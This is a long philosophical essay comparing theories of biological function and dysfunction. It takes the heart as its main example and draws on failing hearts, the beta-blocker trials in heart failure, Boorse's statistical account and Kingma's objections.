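For Mossio and colleagues, a dysfunctional part is one that the organism still produces and maintains but that no longer contributes as it should. This simple account leaves little room for degrees of dysfunction. If a part counts as working properly whenever the organism keeps itself going, every part seems to work properly until the animal dies. When a heart stops completely, the organisation that set the standard lasts only a few minutes longer.

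In a 2015 book, Moreno and Mossio tried to account for partial failure by appealing to regulation. In their example, danger prompts the nervous system to shift the body from rest to running, but a coronary artery, which supplies the heart muscle, cannot widen enough for the extra flow. The artery malfunctions because it cannot adjust to the shift. Barandiaran objects that this definition is too restrictive. Under it, an artery that had narrowed enough to do harm even at rest would not count as malfunctioning. Neither would a nervous system that failed to respond to danger, unless some higher regulator was directing it.

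His alternative starts from three kinds of state a living organism can be in. In a viable state, it will survive if conditions stay as they are; in a precarious state, it will die unless something changes; and in a terminal state, nothing can save it. For each precarious state, he asks for the minimum constant rate at which some activity must change to keep the organism from entering a terminal state. These minimum rates make up what he calls the normative field, and a part works properly when its activity changes in the required direction and fast enough.

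A calculation with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose a person is running uphill from a fire, the body needs 10 litres of blood a minute, and the heart is delivering 5. The person will die if the total shortfall reaches 10 litres. If output rises steadily by *r* litres per minute every minute, the gap closes after 5/*r* minutes. The shortfall shrinks steadily from 5 to zero over that time, so its total is:

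½ × 5 × 5/*r* = 12.5/*r*

This stays below 10 only if *r* is greater than 1.25. If the person had already used half the allowance, *r* would have to be greater than 2.5, so the requirement gets stricter as death gets closer.

| Change in output each minute | Total shortfall | Barandiaran's term |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1.5 litres per minute | Stops growing at about 8.3 litres | Proper functioning |
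| Rises by 1 litre per minute | Reaches 10 litres after about 2.8 minutes | Subfunction |
| Falls by 1 litre per minute | Reaches 10 litres after about 1.7 minutes | Malfunction |
| Does not change | Reaches 10 litres after 2 minutes | Nonfunction |

Barandiaran illustrates the three kinds of failure with body temperature, and all three occur in the heart. Chronotropic incompetence is subfunction when the heart speeds up during exercise, but not enough. In some patients, the signal between the upper and lower chambers fails more often as exercise gets harder, so the pumping rate drops when it should rise. This is malfunction, which also includes activity that varies at random. A heart that has stopped is nonfunctional, and so is one whose muscle quivers without moving blood. A part that does nothing when nothing is required of it isn't dysfunctional.

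The theory also needs a way to identify which part is at fault. Barandiaran suggests asking, for each part, whether a change within its physical limits would correct the problem, and then tracing the causes back from there. In a vasovagal faint, the heart could beat faster if the vagus nerve were not slowing it, so the fault is traced to the nerves. The nerve signal is wrong because it deprives the brain of blood. This explains what is wrong with the nerves without appealing to another regulator, which was difficult on the control account.

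Compensation makes it harder to say where a dysfunction lies. Wayne Christensen, another organisational theorist, wrote in 2012 that when a heart stops, the dysfunction belongs to the whole network and goes away if an artificial heart takes over. Barandiaran points out that this makes it unclear how we can say a pacemaker needs recharging because the heart is dysfunctional. His own answer is that compensation usually does some harm elsewhere in the body. A healthy kidney can do the work of a damaged one, for example, but years of overwork may scar it. This is a good answer for kidneys, but a device that replaced a part perfectly, without harming the rest of the body, would still be a problem for him.

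A more serious difficulty is that the normative field requires a change only when the organism is heading for death. A transplant patient who gets breathless on the stairs can stop and rest, and may be in no danger. Barandiaran could say that the leg muscles rely on the heart for more blood than they are getting, so the heart is failing to supply them properly. That is probably right, but it sets the standard by what other parts need to work well, which can be considerably more than the organism needs to survive.

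### Sperm, salmon and cells that kill themselves

Sperm surely have a function, but they do not help keep the man who makes them alive. Mossio and colleagues accepted in 2009 that reproductive parts have no function in relation to the individual, and suggested that these parts might have one in a larger system of many organisms. In 2006, the philosopher Craig Delancey had argued for two separate kinds of function, one for parts that maintain the individual and another for parts that produce new individuals.

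Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, defend a single definition of function. A child's organisation comes causally and materially from its parents' organisation and is of the same kind. They therefore treat parent and child as stages of one organisation that outlasts both. Sperm help maintain this longer-lasting organisation by replacing the individuals in it, much as the gut helps maintain a body by supplying material for new proteins.

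Counting a family line as a self-maintaining system keeps the definition unified, but it means there are two things to maintain, the organism and the line, and these can conflict. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die, and their own hormones contribute to the collapse of their bodies. Whether this is failure or success depends on whether the standard is the survival of the fish or the continuation of the line. The account needs a way to choose between these standards, or it must accept both.

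An organisational theory can account for cell death within a larger body. As a human hand forms in the womb, the cells between the fingers kill themselves with proteins they have made. These proteins destroy the cell but help build the body, which in turn produces such cells, so they have a function in the body. Bacteria are a harder case, because some kill themselves when a virus infects them, which protects their neighbours, but they are not part of a larger body. An organisational theorist therefore has to argue separately that the colony or the line of descent maintains itself.

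### A shorter history

If the relevant organisation spans many generations, the account starts to look historical. Artiga and Martínez argued in 2016 that it is ultimately etiological, meaning that it explains a part's function by how the part came to be there. Bich reports that Mossio and Saborido replied the same year, agreeing that their account also explains why a part is present but saying that what matters is the maintenance of an organisation, not natural selection.

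Both sides seem to be right. Even within one life, "the heart is there because it pumps" refers to earlier pumping, so some history is involved. But the organisational and selected-effects accounts differ on particular cases. On the organisational account, the first light-sensitive patch of skin could have a function as soon as it helped to maintain the animal that grew it. An organ that selection favoured until recently has no function now if it has stopped contributing to the organism's maintenance. A part also doesn't need to have outcompeted anything to have a function. Swampman's heart would have one almost at once, since his body starts to maintain it with the first few beats.

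### Staying alive as a standard

Mossio and colleagues say that a living system must behave in certain ways because otherwise it would cease to exist. A critic can reply that a snowman must also stay cold or cease to exist, yet a melting snowman violates no norm. Organisational theorists would answer that a snowman does nothing to keep itself cold, whereas an organism exists because of its own activity. This does distinguish organisms from snowmen, but a flame also exists because of its own activity. Mossio and colleagues think that maintaining itself in this way is enough for a system to have norms, though not functions, so a flickering candle flame would apparently fall short of a norm. Bich's account avoids this result because a flame has no regulators.

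A critic can still ask why an organism ought to continue existing. Peter McLaughlin's answer, from 2001, which Saborido and colleagues quote, is that a function has to be good for the system. He holds that an organism's characteristic activity is to keep reproducing itself, so whatever is good for that activity is good for the organism. This is goodness only in the modest sense that Geach described, but the argument depends on self-reproduction, in McLaughlin's broad sense, being what organisms characteristically do. That is plausible, though the salmon example shows that it doesn't settle whether the individual or the lineage should last.

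Organisational theorists often trace their view to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790), which describes an organism as a "natural purpose", a whole that exists for its parts as they exist for it. Scholars disagree about how literally to take this, and Bich cites Gambarotto and Nahas's 2022 distinction between two ways of following Kant. On the heuristic approach, thinking of organisms as purposive is a useful way to study them. On the naturalistic approach, which Bich takes, organisms really have purposes, and science can explain how. If purposes are only a useful way of studying hearts, the standard comes from the biologist and the critic is largely right.

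Barandiaran uses Kant differently. He treats norms as conditions that must hold for the organism to exist at all, and suspects that Moreno and Mossio went wrong by treating them as causes at work in the body. If a biologist can observe a living dog, its heart must already have been pumping well enough. This makes the standard much less arbitrary, because it comes from what this dog's existence requires, regardless of the biologist's interests. It doesn't show that the dog's death would be bad, but a claim about function doesn't need it to. A dying patient's heart is still failing even if her decision to refuse a pacemaker is reasonable.

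## Function as causal role, typical performance or contribution to a goal

A physiologist can find out what a heart contributes to the circulation without knowing its ancestry or asking whether the animal ought to go on living. Cummins based his account of function on this kind of work. Christopher Boorse and Gualtiero Piccinini also start from what hearts do now, but they count only contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival, as functions.

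### Taking a capacity apart

Cummins describes two ways of explaining why something can do what it does. We can explain why some objects rise when released underwater using only Archimedes' principle and the fact that they weigh less than the water they displace. We explain an assembly line's ability to turn out a product by breaking the job into simpler tasks, saying which worker or machine does each, and describing how the tasks fit together. A worker's function on the line is whichever of his abilities we need to mention in that explanation, so whistling while he works is not part of his function.

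Cummins's definition generalises this. The function of a part X in a system S is to do F, relative to an explanation of S's capacity to do G, when two conditions hold:

- X is capable of doing F in S.
- The explanation accounts properly for S's capacity to do G, and it does so partly by citing X's capacity to do F.

In the usual example, S is the circulatory system and G is the transport of food, oxygen and wastes. The heart pumps, its valves keep the blood moving one way, the arteries direct it, and the smallest vessels let oxygen through their walls. Together these capacities explain the transport, so pumping is the heart's function relative to that explanation. A physiologist can then treat the heart as the system and explain its pumping by what its muscle cells and pacemaker cells do, then analyze those cells in the same way, until the explanation uses only ordinary physics and chemistry.

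This is a good description of much of physiology. It also explains how Harvey could work out what the heart contributes without a theory of evolution. Cummins thinks a trait can have a function even if it doesn't help the organism survive. If pigeons had so much food and so few serious predators that flying became a waste of energy, he argues, biologists would still want to know how pigeons fly and would still say that the wings have the function of enabling flight. He is right about what biologists would want to explain. But someone could grant that the wings enable these pigeons to fly and still doubt that the wings are *for* flying any longer.

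### Too many functions

Almost anything can help to explain something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives Paul Griffiths's example of a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt helps to explain how the pipe controls the flow, so it seems to have a function.

Cummins raises a similar case against his own account. Every part of a mammal's circulatory system makes a sound, and the sounds combine into a general circulatory noise. The heart's beat explains why the noise throbs and why its tempo varies. He replies that such an explanation is worth giving only when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's capacity and different in kind from it, so that the explanation depends mostly on how the parts are organised. Combining smaller noises into a larger one requires hardly any organisation,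 so there is little point in talking about functions in this case. He admits that this is a matter of degree and that some philosophers will find it disappointing.

The reply deals with the circulatory noise and probably the dirt, but not the stethoscope. An explanation of how a clinic detects leaking heart valves would include the doctor's training, the stethoscope and the heart's capacity to make sounds. Making a sound is much simpler than making a diagnosis and quite unlike it, and the explanation depends heavily on how the clinic is organised. This is a good explanation by Cummins's own test, so relative to it the heart functions as a noise-maker. Davies would limit functions to the parts of hierarchically organised systems, but clinics are hierarchically organised too.

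Cummins would probably accept the result. He says that calling the heart a noise-maker would not even sound odd if a psychologist were using its thumping to explain something about the mind. On his view, pumping sounds like *the* function only because people usually have the circulation in mind. This is consistent, but it means that nothing about the heart itself makes pumping its function any more than thumping. The same reasoning applies to harmful effects. A pathologist explaining how a diseased artery causes a heart attack will cite what the fatty deposit in its wall does, and the deposit then has a function relative to that explanation.

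### A heart that could pump with help

The first condition in Cummins's definition seems to deny a function to a heart that cannot pump. The philosopher Brandon Conley argued in 2023 that Cummins and his critics both drew this conclusion too quickly, because "capable of pumping" does not specify the conditions. A doctor who tells a patient that his heart is failing but treatable means that it can't pump efficiently now but could with medication or surgery. She would be contradicting herself if both claims were about the same capacity.

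Conley uses this to fit dysfunction into Cummins's definition. A healthy heart pumps efficiently when it has blood to pump and the other ordinary conditions hold. A failing heart also needs something to restore its strength in proportion to the blood pressure. If it requires medication to pump efficiently, the circulation requires that medication to deliver oxygen efficiently. The same explanation therefore covers the healthy patient and the sick one, with an extra condition for the sick one. The failing heart has the function because its capacity to pump, however limited, still explains what the circulation can do. It is dysfunctional because it needs more help than the standard allows. A spleen that fails to pump isn't dysfunctional, because the circulation doesn't depend in this way on the conditions under which a spleen might pump. Conley adds that nobody has to be able to supply the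 missing condition in practice, so the account also covers a heart that is past repair.

This answers the charge of contradiction, but it assumes a standard. Many things could pump blood with enough surgery, so we need to know which conditions count as ordinary and which count as extra help. Conley deliberately leaves this open, and mentions statistics, evolutionary history and human attitudes among the possible ways to settle it. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, summarise him as saying that a malfunctioning part fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. That summary already assumes comparison with other hearts as the standard, an option Boorse developed most fully.

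### Typical efficiency

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, wanted a definition of disease that natural science could apply without judging what is good for people. It has four parts:

1. The reference class is a group of organisms that share a functional design, in practice an age group of one sex of a species.
2. A part's normal function is the contribution it typically makes, in that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
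3. An organism is healthy when each part is ready to perform its normal functions, on typical occasions, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency.

The heart's sounds are not a function on this definition, because they do not typically help an animal survive or reproduce. A single lucky benefit does not count either. If a squirrel catches its tail in a crack and so avoids running under a car, protection from cars does not become a function of squirrels' tails.

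Two of Boorse's words, "ready" and "efficiency", matter for the heart. Because a part must be ready to work, a haemophiliac who never gets cut still has a disease, since his blood would not clot if he did, and a heart that could not cope with a flight of stairs is defective even while its owner sits in a chair. Efficiency is how well a process serves survival and reproduction, rather than how much of the process there is. An overactive thyroid secretes more hormone than usual but serves the body worse. A long-distance runner's heart is unusually good, and Boorse sets no upper limit on efficiency.

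Boorse (2024) now prefers "pathological condition" to "disease" because it is broader and more accurate. An injury, for example, is pathological, although few people would call it a disease.

### When most hearts are impaired

Boorse says that the line between typical and subnormal efficiency is conventional, as it must be for anything that varies continuously. Invented figures for ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat, can illustrate the consequences. The measure is imperfect, because a stiff heart can eject a normal share of too little blood, but it is adequate for this purpose.

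Suppose that ejection fractions among men in their fifties form a bell curve with an average of 62% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If doctors set the cutoff for disease two standard deviations below the average, at 52%, about 2.3% of the men fall below it. A man at 45% is well below the cutoff, so his heart is diseased.

Then a virus infects 80% of the men and lowers each infected man's value by 20 points. The new average is

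0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 62 = 46

The spread grows as well, because there are now two groups of men far apart. The new standard deviation is

√(5² + 0.8 × 0.2 × 20²) = √89 ≈ 9.4

| | Before the virus | After the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Average ejection fraction | 62% | 46% |
| Standard deviation | 5 points | 9.4 points |
| Line between typical and subnormal | 52% | about 27% |
| Men below the line | 2.3% | about 0.1% |
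| A man at 45% | Diseased | Typical |

If a heart is diseased only when it performs far below what is typical in the population, almost no hearts would count as diseased after an epidemic that damaged four in five, because damaged hearts would then be typical. Always classing the lowest 2.3% as diseased doesn't help much, because the epidemic would leave the number of men counted as diseased unchanged.

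Boorse knew that some diseases are nearly universal, and one of his several answers to this problem appeals to location. Almost everyone has some fatty deposits in the arteries, but at any given spot most people's arteries are clear, so each deposit is atypical where it occurs. This answer doesn't work for a nearly universal virus that weakens the whole heart.

Boorse gives a better answer by adding a clause to the definition that counts any limitation caused by environmental agents as a disease, however common it is. The virus is such an agent, so the infected hearts are diseased. If everyone inherited the same weakness, Boorse would not call it a disease. He also admits that his account treats the ordinary decline of old age as healthy, since it compares old hearts with other old hearts, and that some medical authors disagree.

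Boorse could also say that "typical" means typical over a long period, and he does describe diseases as failures to reach a level the species has reached for millennia. If the comparison includes men from before the epidemic, the epidemic hardly changes the average. But then a heart's function depends partly on past hearts, and Boorse, like selection theorists, would have to say how far back to go.

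### Who belongs in the comparison

Whether a heart counts as normal also depends on which hearts we compare it with. An ordinary fifty-year-old man's heart is typical for his age and sex but poor by the standards of marathon runners. A failing heart would be typical if we compared it only with other failing hearts.

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, makes this objection using heavy drinkers, whose damaged livers are normal for their group. Boorse does not want heavy drinkers to count as a reference class, but he can't exclude them because they are ill, since he uses reference classes to define illness. He needs some plain fact that excludes them, and Kingma searches the wording of his definition for one.

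Calling a class of organisms "natural" doesn't distinguish it from a group that shares a disease, since diseases also occur in nature. Taking "natural" to mean "common" doesn't help, because short-sightedness is common, and queen bees are surely a proper class even though they are rare. "Uniform" fails too, because people with the same genetic syndrome can be strikingly alike. If "design" means what the genes specify, it includes Huntington's disease as well as sex. Natural selection might separate designs from defects, but Boorse denies that evolution is relevant to health.

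Kingma's most pointed example is homosexuality. On Boorse's account it is a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function among men, though he insists that this does not make it bad or in need of treatment. If sexual orientation is added to the list of reference classes, homosexuality counts as healthy. Kingma argues that no fact determines which list is right, so anyone who chooses a list has already decided whether homosexuality is a disease.

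She expects Boorse to reply that age and sex are the classes that the medical concept of health uses, just as wood is wood whether or not anyone prefers to build with it. She grants this but says it reduces his claim to the more modest one that, *given* the classes, the facts determine who is healthy. Wiśniewski (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, tries to pick out the classes by their members' prospects of survival and reproduction. But newborns have worse prospects than older children, and nobody thinks being newborn is an illness.

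Kingma seems to be right that statistics cannot determine the reference class. This weakens Boorse's standard for how well hearts should pump more than it weakens the claim that hearts are for pumping. In every class anyone has proposed, including patients with heart failure, hearts typically keep people alive by pumping. But whether an eighty-year-old's slightly stiff heart is healthy depends entirely on whether we compare it with the hearts of other eighty-year-olds or with those of thirty-year-olds.

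### Contribution to a goal

Piccinini, working with Corey Maley and Justin Garson, has tried to improve on Boorse. In the abstract of *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, on the Brains Blog, Maley and Piccinini define functions as stable causal contributions to the objective goals of organisms in a biological population. Boorse explained goals by the way organisms adjust their behaviour to reach a constant result, and let biologists' interests decide which of the many results count as the highest goals. Dong and Piccinini instead list four biological goals that organisms must pursue for their populations to continue: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Sperm therefore have a function because they contribute to reproduction, whereas the organisational account gives them one by treating a family line as a single long-lived organism.

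A heart that is contributing nothing still has its function, because hearts in general regularly contribute to survival. The word "regularly" excludes flukes. Dong and Piccinini imagine someone whose headache sends him out to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys his office. The headache saves his life, but preventing death by bombing is not a function of headaches.

Rubner argues that this account nevertheless fails to separate functions from accidents. Heart sounds may illustrate the problem, since in a country where doctors listen to every baby's chest, they reliably save some lives every year. His own definition refers to a typical way parts of a type contribute to a goal in a given circumstance. Polar bears' fur, for instance, keeps them warm in the Arctic but would not in the tropics. This definition is more careful about conditions, but he would need to explain why a medical examination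 is not another circumstance in which hearts typically contribute to the goal by making a noise.

Having more than one goal creates another problem, because a trait can serve one and harm another. *Survival, reproduction, and functional efficiency* raises this objection to Boorse. If we combine survival and reproduction into a single measure, biological fitness, hereditary breast and ovarian cancer syndrome does not count as a disorder. Without that measure, it is unclear how to combine them without a value judgment. A heart disease that strikes only after people have raised their children would be a similar case.

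### Appropriate rates in appropriate situations

A heart can pump and still fail because it pumps too little for what the organism is doing. Garson and Piccinini's *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations* (2014) therefore adds two requirements to Boorse's theory. In their version, a function is a non-negligible contribution to survival or to inclusive fitness, which counts the offspring of relatives as well as the organism's own. The appropriate situations are the typical ones in which the trait makes that contribution, and the appropriate rate is one at which the trait contributes adequately in those situations.

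The invented figures below apply this to three hearts, assuming the body needs 4.5 litres of blood a minute at rest and 12 on a steep climb.

| Heart and situation | Beats per minute | Blood per beat (ml) | Output (litres per minute) | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow heart, at rest | 45 | 70 | 3.2 | No |
| Athlete's heart, at rest | 45 | 110 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Athlete's heart, climbing | 95 | 130 | 12.4 | Yes |
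| Heart that stays slow, at rest | 60 | 75 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Heart that stays slow, climbing | 80 | 100 | 8.0 | No |

The first two hearts beat at the same rate, but only one is failing. The account distinguishes them by the rate at which each heart delivers blood, which a doctor could not judge from the pulse alone. The third heart works normally until its owner starts to climb, and then its output falls a third short. These classifications are correct, and no one has to record a nerve signal to make them.

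The account also handles the epidemic better than Boorse's does. If an ejection fraction of 45% leaves a man's tissues short of blood, his heart is pumping at an inadequate rate, no matter how many other people have the same problem.

"Adequate" is still vague. Few people in cities need to climb anything steep to survive, so the third heart may be adequate for a clerk but not for a shepherd. Garson and Piccinini can appeal to what is typical for the population, but Piccinini says in *Function Drives Structural Development* that functions are contributions to organisms' goals within reference classes in a population. Someone has to choose those classes, so Kingma's earlier objection applies again.

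### Harmful situations

In 2010 Kingma published a second objection, a dilemma about situations, and Garson and Piccinini wrote their paper as a reply to it. A heart pumps less during sleep than during a run. If we ignore the situation and compare both with one average, healthy sleepers seem to have failing hearts. So we should compare sleepers with sleepers and runners with runners. But then we should presumably also compare people who have taken a poison with others who have taken it, and they typically do badly. Thorell gives the example of liver failure, which is the typical response to an overdose of paracetamol. A dangerously slow heart is likewise typical after a large overdose of beta blockers, so it would count as normal on this comparison.

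Boorse's clause about environmental agents appears to cover the overdose, since a drug comes from outside and limits what the heart can do. But it would also cover a heavy meal, which draws blood to the gut and leaves less for the muscles, and people don't consider that a disease.

Hausman (2014), who thinks Boorse is close to the truth, proposes comparing how efficiently parts work in a benchmark environment. A sleeper's heart would speed up if he got up and ran, whereas a liver destroyed by paracetamol would work poorly in any environment. This test works well for lasting damage, but it is less clear how to apply it to the overdosed heart, which would recover once the drug had gone. If the drug in the blood is part of the heart's environment, then the heart is fine in the benchmark environment. If the drug is part of the patient's internal state, the heart is failing, as a doctor would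 say, but we need a reason to classify the drug that way.

Garson and Piccinini have a more direct reply, because they require an adequate contribution, not merely a typical one. The overdosed heart is not delivering enough blood to keep its owner alive, so it is failing even if every heart would respond to the overdose in the same way. But this reply doesn't handle another of Kingma's examples. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because its owner is exercising hard or because a poison has paralysed it. Only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning, even though neither is contributing anything to its owner's goals at that moment.

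In *Teleological Functions*, a post on the Brains Blog, Piccinini concedes that his earlier account could not tell the two stomachs apart. He adds that rival accounts can't either, although their defenders haven't noticed. His solution is that organisms have limited resources and sometimes have to neglect one function to perform another. The runner's stomach stops because her legs are using the blood, which is a tradeoff rather than a malfunction. When poison stops a stomach, no other function benefits. In the abstract of his chapter *Functional Mechanisms*, he includes this condition in the definition, saying that a part should perform its function at an adequate rate unless the organism has more urgent functions to perform.

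The solution gives sensible answers about hearts. Someone who faints at the sight of a needle gains nothing from the slowing of his heart, so something in his body is malfunctioning. If fainting slowed the bleeding from a real wound enough to save people's lives, the slowing might instead be a tradeoff. To tell which it is, we would have to find out whether fainting has this effect.

The weak point is the word "urgent". Running from a bear is more urgent for survival than digesting lunch, but jogging round a park usually isn't, and it stops the stomach in the same way. Piccinini does allow organisms to have goals that aren't biological, so he could count the jogger's wish to run as one. But then whether her stomach is malfunctioning would depend partly on what she wants to do.

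## Where the accounts disagree about a failing heart

In ventricular fibrillation, the electrical wave that normally makes the heart's main pumping chambers squeeze breaks up into many small, disorganised ones. The muscle quivers and moves almost no blood. The person usually passes out within seconds, and dies within minutes unless an electric shock restores a normal rhythm. This is a clear case of dysfunction, and defenders of nearly every account would agree.

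Theorists would give different reasons for calling a fibrillating heart dysfunctional. A selection theorist would say that hearts spread because they pumped, and this one doesn't. On the control account, the heart has failed because it no longer responds to regulation. When blood pressure collapses, the nerves drive the heart as hard as they can, but even if its pacemaker cells speed up, the quivering chambers don't follow them. Organisational theorists would say that the body, including the heart, is losing the blood flow that maintains it. For Boorse and Piccinini, the heart is contributing nothing to survival when survival depends on it.

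Cummins is the exception, because on his view a heart that can't pump has lost the function of pumping. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* (Conley, 2023) amends his definition in a way that avoids this result, because a fibrillating heart can still pump with extra help, in this case a shock.

Conley also points out that all sides treat a dysfunctional part as one that lacks some normal contribution to a larger system. They disagree about what makes a contribution normal. Pumping is what selection favoured in hearts, what their regulators promote, what the body needs and what most hearts do. A fibrillating heart falls short on all these standards, so we can't use it to tell which of them matters.

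The accounts differ slightly about a heart that surgeons have stopped with a drug while a machine circulates the blood. The machine keeps the pressure up, so the pressure reflex has nothing to correct, and on the control account the heart hasn't failed. Christensen would probably agree, since he attributes dysfunction to the whole network and the machine has taken over the missing task. On Conley's account the heart seems dysfunctional, because it can't pump until conditions change, unless he counts the drug as an unusual condition rather than as part of the heart's state. Most people would say that stopping the heart for surgery doesn't make it defective.

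### A signal that damages the heart

In chronic heart failure, the heart can't pump as much blood as the tissues need, or can do so only when blood fills it at an abnormally high pressure. The body's response makes the problem worse over time:

1. A weak heart pumps less blood, so the pressure in the arteries tends to fall.
2. The sympathetic nerves, and hormones such as adrenaline, make the heart beat faster and harder and narrow the vessels, much as they would after a bad cut.
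3. This supports the pressure for a while, but the heart now has to push against narrower vessels.
4. Over months, the constant stimulation kills heart muscle cells and causes scarring, as *Optimizing Cardiovascular Outcomes With Bisoprolol* explains.
5. The heart becomes weaker still, so the stimulation continues.

Beta blockers interrupt this process by blocking the signal where it reaches the heart. They slow the heart and weaken its contractions, according to *The Combination of Beta-Blockers and ACE Inhibitors*. Doctors avoided giving these drugs to patients with heart failure for many years because these effects seemed harmful to an already weak heart.

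Two large trials helped to change their minds. *The Cardiac Insufficiency Bisoprolol Study II (CIBIS-II)* (1999) enrolled 2,647 European patients who had symptoms with slight exertion or even at rest, and whose hearts pumped out 35% or less of their blood with each beat. All were already taking standard drugs. Researchers randomly assigned 1,327 to the beta blocker bisoprolol and 1,320 to a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. Over an average of 1.3 years, 228 patients (17.3%) died on the placebo and 156 (11.8%) died on bisoprolol, or about one fewer death for every 18 patients treated.

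*Effect of metoprolol CR/XL in chronic heart failure* (1999) reports the other trial, known as MERIT-HF, which included some patients with milder symptoms. The researchers assigned 1,990 patients to metoprolol, another beta blocker, and 2,001 to a placebo. After an average of one year, 145 patients had died on metoprolol and 217 on the placebo. Both trials ended early because the drugs were working so well. Stopping early can exaggerate a benefit, but both trials found that the drug cut the death rate by about a third, and a later trial of a third beta blocker, carvedilol, found a similar reduction.

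Everyone can agree that these patients' hearts are dysfunctional, since they pump too little. It is less clear whether the nerves that drive the heart are dysfunctional too. The trials show that patients live longer when a drug blocks part of the signal from these nerves, but this doesn't prove that the signal is faulty. Transplant patients also live longer on drugs that suppress the immune system, even though an immune system that attacks a donor heart is doing roughly what immune systems are for.

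### Whether the nerves are at fault

Selection presumably favoured the sympathetic response because it kept animals alive while they bled, fought or ran away. Few of our ancestors can have lived for years with a badly weakened heart. In heart failure, the nerves keep up this response for far longer than the emergencies in which it helped. On the selected-effects account, they are probably not dysfunctional, even though their activity is harmful, because they are still doing what selection favoured.

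Selection theorists disagree about what dysfunction requires, but their disagreement doesn't change this answer. According to Garson, a trait is dysfunctional only if its own constitution prevents it from performing its function. *Biological functions and dysfunctions* (2024) proposes instead that a trait is dysfunctional when it lacks the dispositions for which it was selected, whether the cause lies in the trait or in its surroundings. Since a disposition can be weaker or stronger, this proposal allows for degrees of dysfunction, which suits a heart that pumps badly. The nerves still have their disposition to respond to low pressure, so they are not dysfunctional under this proposal.

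On the control account, the heart is failing because it responds too weakly to its regulators. A beta blocker such as bisoprolol therefore seems to worsen the failure, at least in the first weeks, because it further weakens the heart's response to the sympathetic nerves. The account can improve on this answer by appealing to other regulators. For example, an overstretched heart releases hormones that restrain the sympathetic nerves, and by their standard the nerves are overactive. But the nerves and the hormones are both regulators, and González de Prado and Saborido's definition doesn't determine which should take priority.

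An organisational theorist can say that the signal is wrong because it is destroying a part the body depends on. A cardiologist would say something close to this, but it is true only over months. From one minute to the next, the same signal may be keeping the patient's blood pressure up. In CIBIS-II, patients started on an eighth of the maximum dose and increased it gradually, and the researchers warned against applying their results to very ill patients who had recently been unstable. So the signal can probably be reduced too fast. Barandiaran requires an activity to change in the right direction and at or above a minimum speed, but here the theory also needs a maximum speed.

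The goal-contribution theorists would probably disagree with one another. Boorse could call the signal pathological because, like an overactive thyroid, it serves survival badly. Hausman would judge the nerves by how they would behave in a benchmark environment, and if that environment includes a healthy heart, they may well behave normally. Piccinini's rule about tradeoffs doesn't settle the matter, because the signal supports survival now but harms it later, and both effects bear on the same goal.

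On the causal-role account, the signal has one function when we explain how the patient's blood pressure stays up and another when we explain how the heart deteriorates. Cummins's definition gives no basis for preferring either explanation.

The table below compares what the accounts imply about these cases and several earlier ones. Some entries extend an account to a case its defenders haven't discussed.

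| Case | Selected effects | Control | Organisational | Causal role, as Conley amends it | Goal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrillating heart | Dysfunctional | Dysfunctional | Dysfunctional | Dysfunctional | Dysfunctional |
| Weak heart in chronic heart failure | Dysfunctional | Dysfunctional | Dysfunctional | Dysfunctional | Dysfunctional |
| Nerves that overdrive the weak heart | Probably not dysfunctional | Depends which regulator sets the standard | Dysfunctional over months | Depends on the standard chosen | Dysfunctional for Boorse, perhaps not for Hausman |
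| Healthy heart during a vasovagal faint | Not dysfunctional | Fails, but is not dysfunctional | Not dysfunctional, because the fault is in the nerves | Not dysfunctional, if normal nerve signals are an ordinary condition | Not dysfunctional, though something else may be |
| Transplanted heart with a leaking valve | Dysfunctional | Dysfunctional, if something still regulates it | Dysfunctional | Dysfunctional | Dysfunctional |
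| Donor heart torn in its box | Dysfunctional | No standard, because nothing regulates it | Dysfunctional, but only because of its type | No function outside a larger system | Dysfunctional because of its type |
| Torn valve in Swampman's heart | Not dysfunctional | Dysfunctional | Dysfunctional | Depends on the standard chosen | Depends whether he belongs to a reference class |

The accounts agree when an ordinary heart in an ordinary body can't pump enough. They disagree mostly about hearts that have an unusual history or are outside a body, which doctors rarely have to classify, and about overactive nerves, which doctors treat every day. The selected-effects answer seems the most natural for the nerves, because they are responding to low pressure just as they always have. But the organisational answer identifies what is killing the patient, which is what she wants to know.

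### Functional and dysfunctional at once

The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg argued in 2022 that Garson's generalised theory produces conflicts of its own. Garson had claimed that drug addiction can be a disorder without being a dysfunction, because it results from competition among synapses, and on his theory whatever wins such a competition has a function. Fagerberg replied that this would make addiction a function and a dysfunction at the same time. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

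1. Suppose that synapses in an addicted person's brain have displaced their rivals because they led to drug-taking. On Garson's theory, the brain system they form then has the function of producing drug-taking.
2. That system includes the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, which natural selection probably favoured because it helps people restrain harmful impulses.
3. In addiction, this region contributes to drug-taking partly by failing to restrain the impulse.
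4. So when the region fails to restrain the impulse, it is performing one function and failing at another, and both are functions in exactly the same sense.

Many parts have two functions and perform only one of them. A male fiddler crab's big claw both attracts mates and serves as a weapon, and a particular claw might look impressive but grip weakly. Fagerberg sees no difficulty in that, because looking impressive and gripping are different effects. In addiction, however, a single effect counts as both success and failure. She also considers a patient whose addiction is cured by brain surgery. On Garson's theory, his brain is now dysfunctional because it has stopped producing drug-taking, which no doctor would say.

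Garson could reply that the individual synapses have the new functions, not the larger system. Fagerberg answers that no single synapse causes drug-taking, and that Garson has shown only that individual synapses compete, not that groups of them do. She doesn't deny that learning can create functions, but she concludes that they differ in kind from evolved ones and that a single theory shouldn't cover both.

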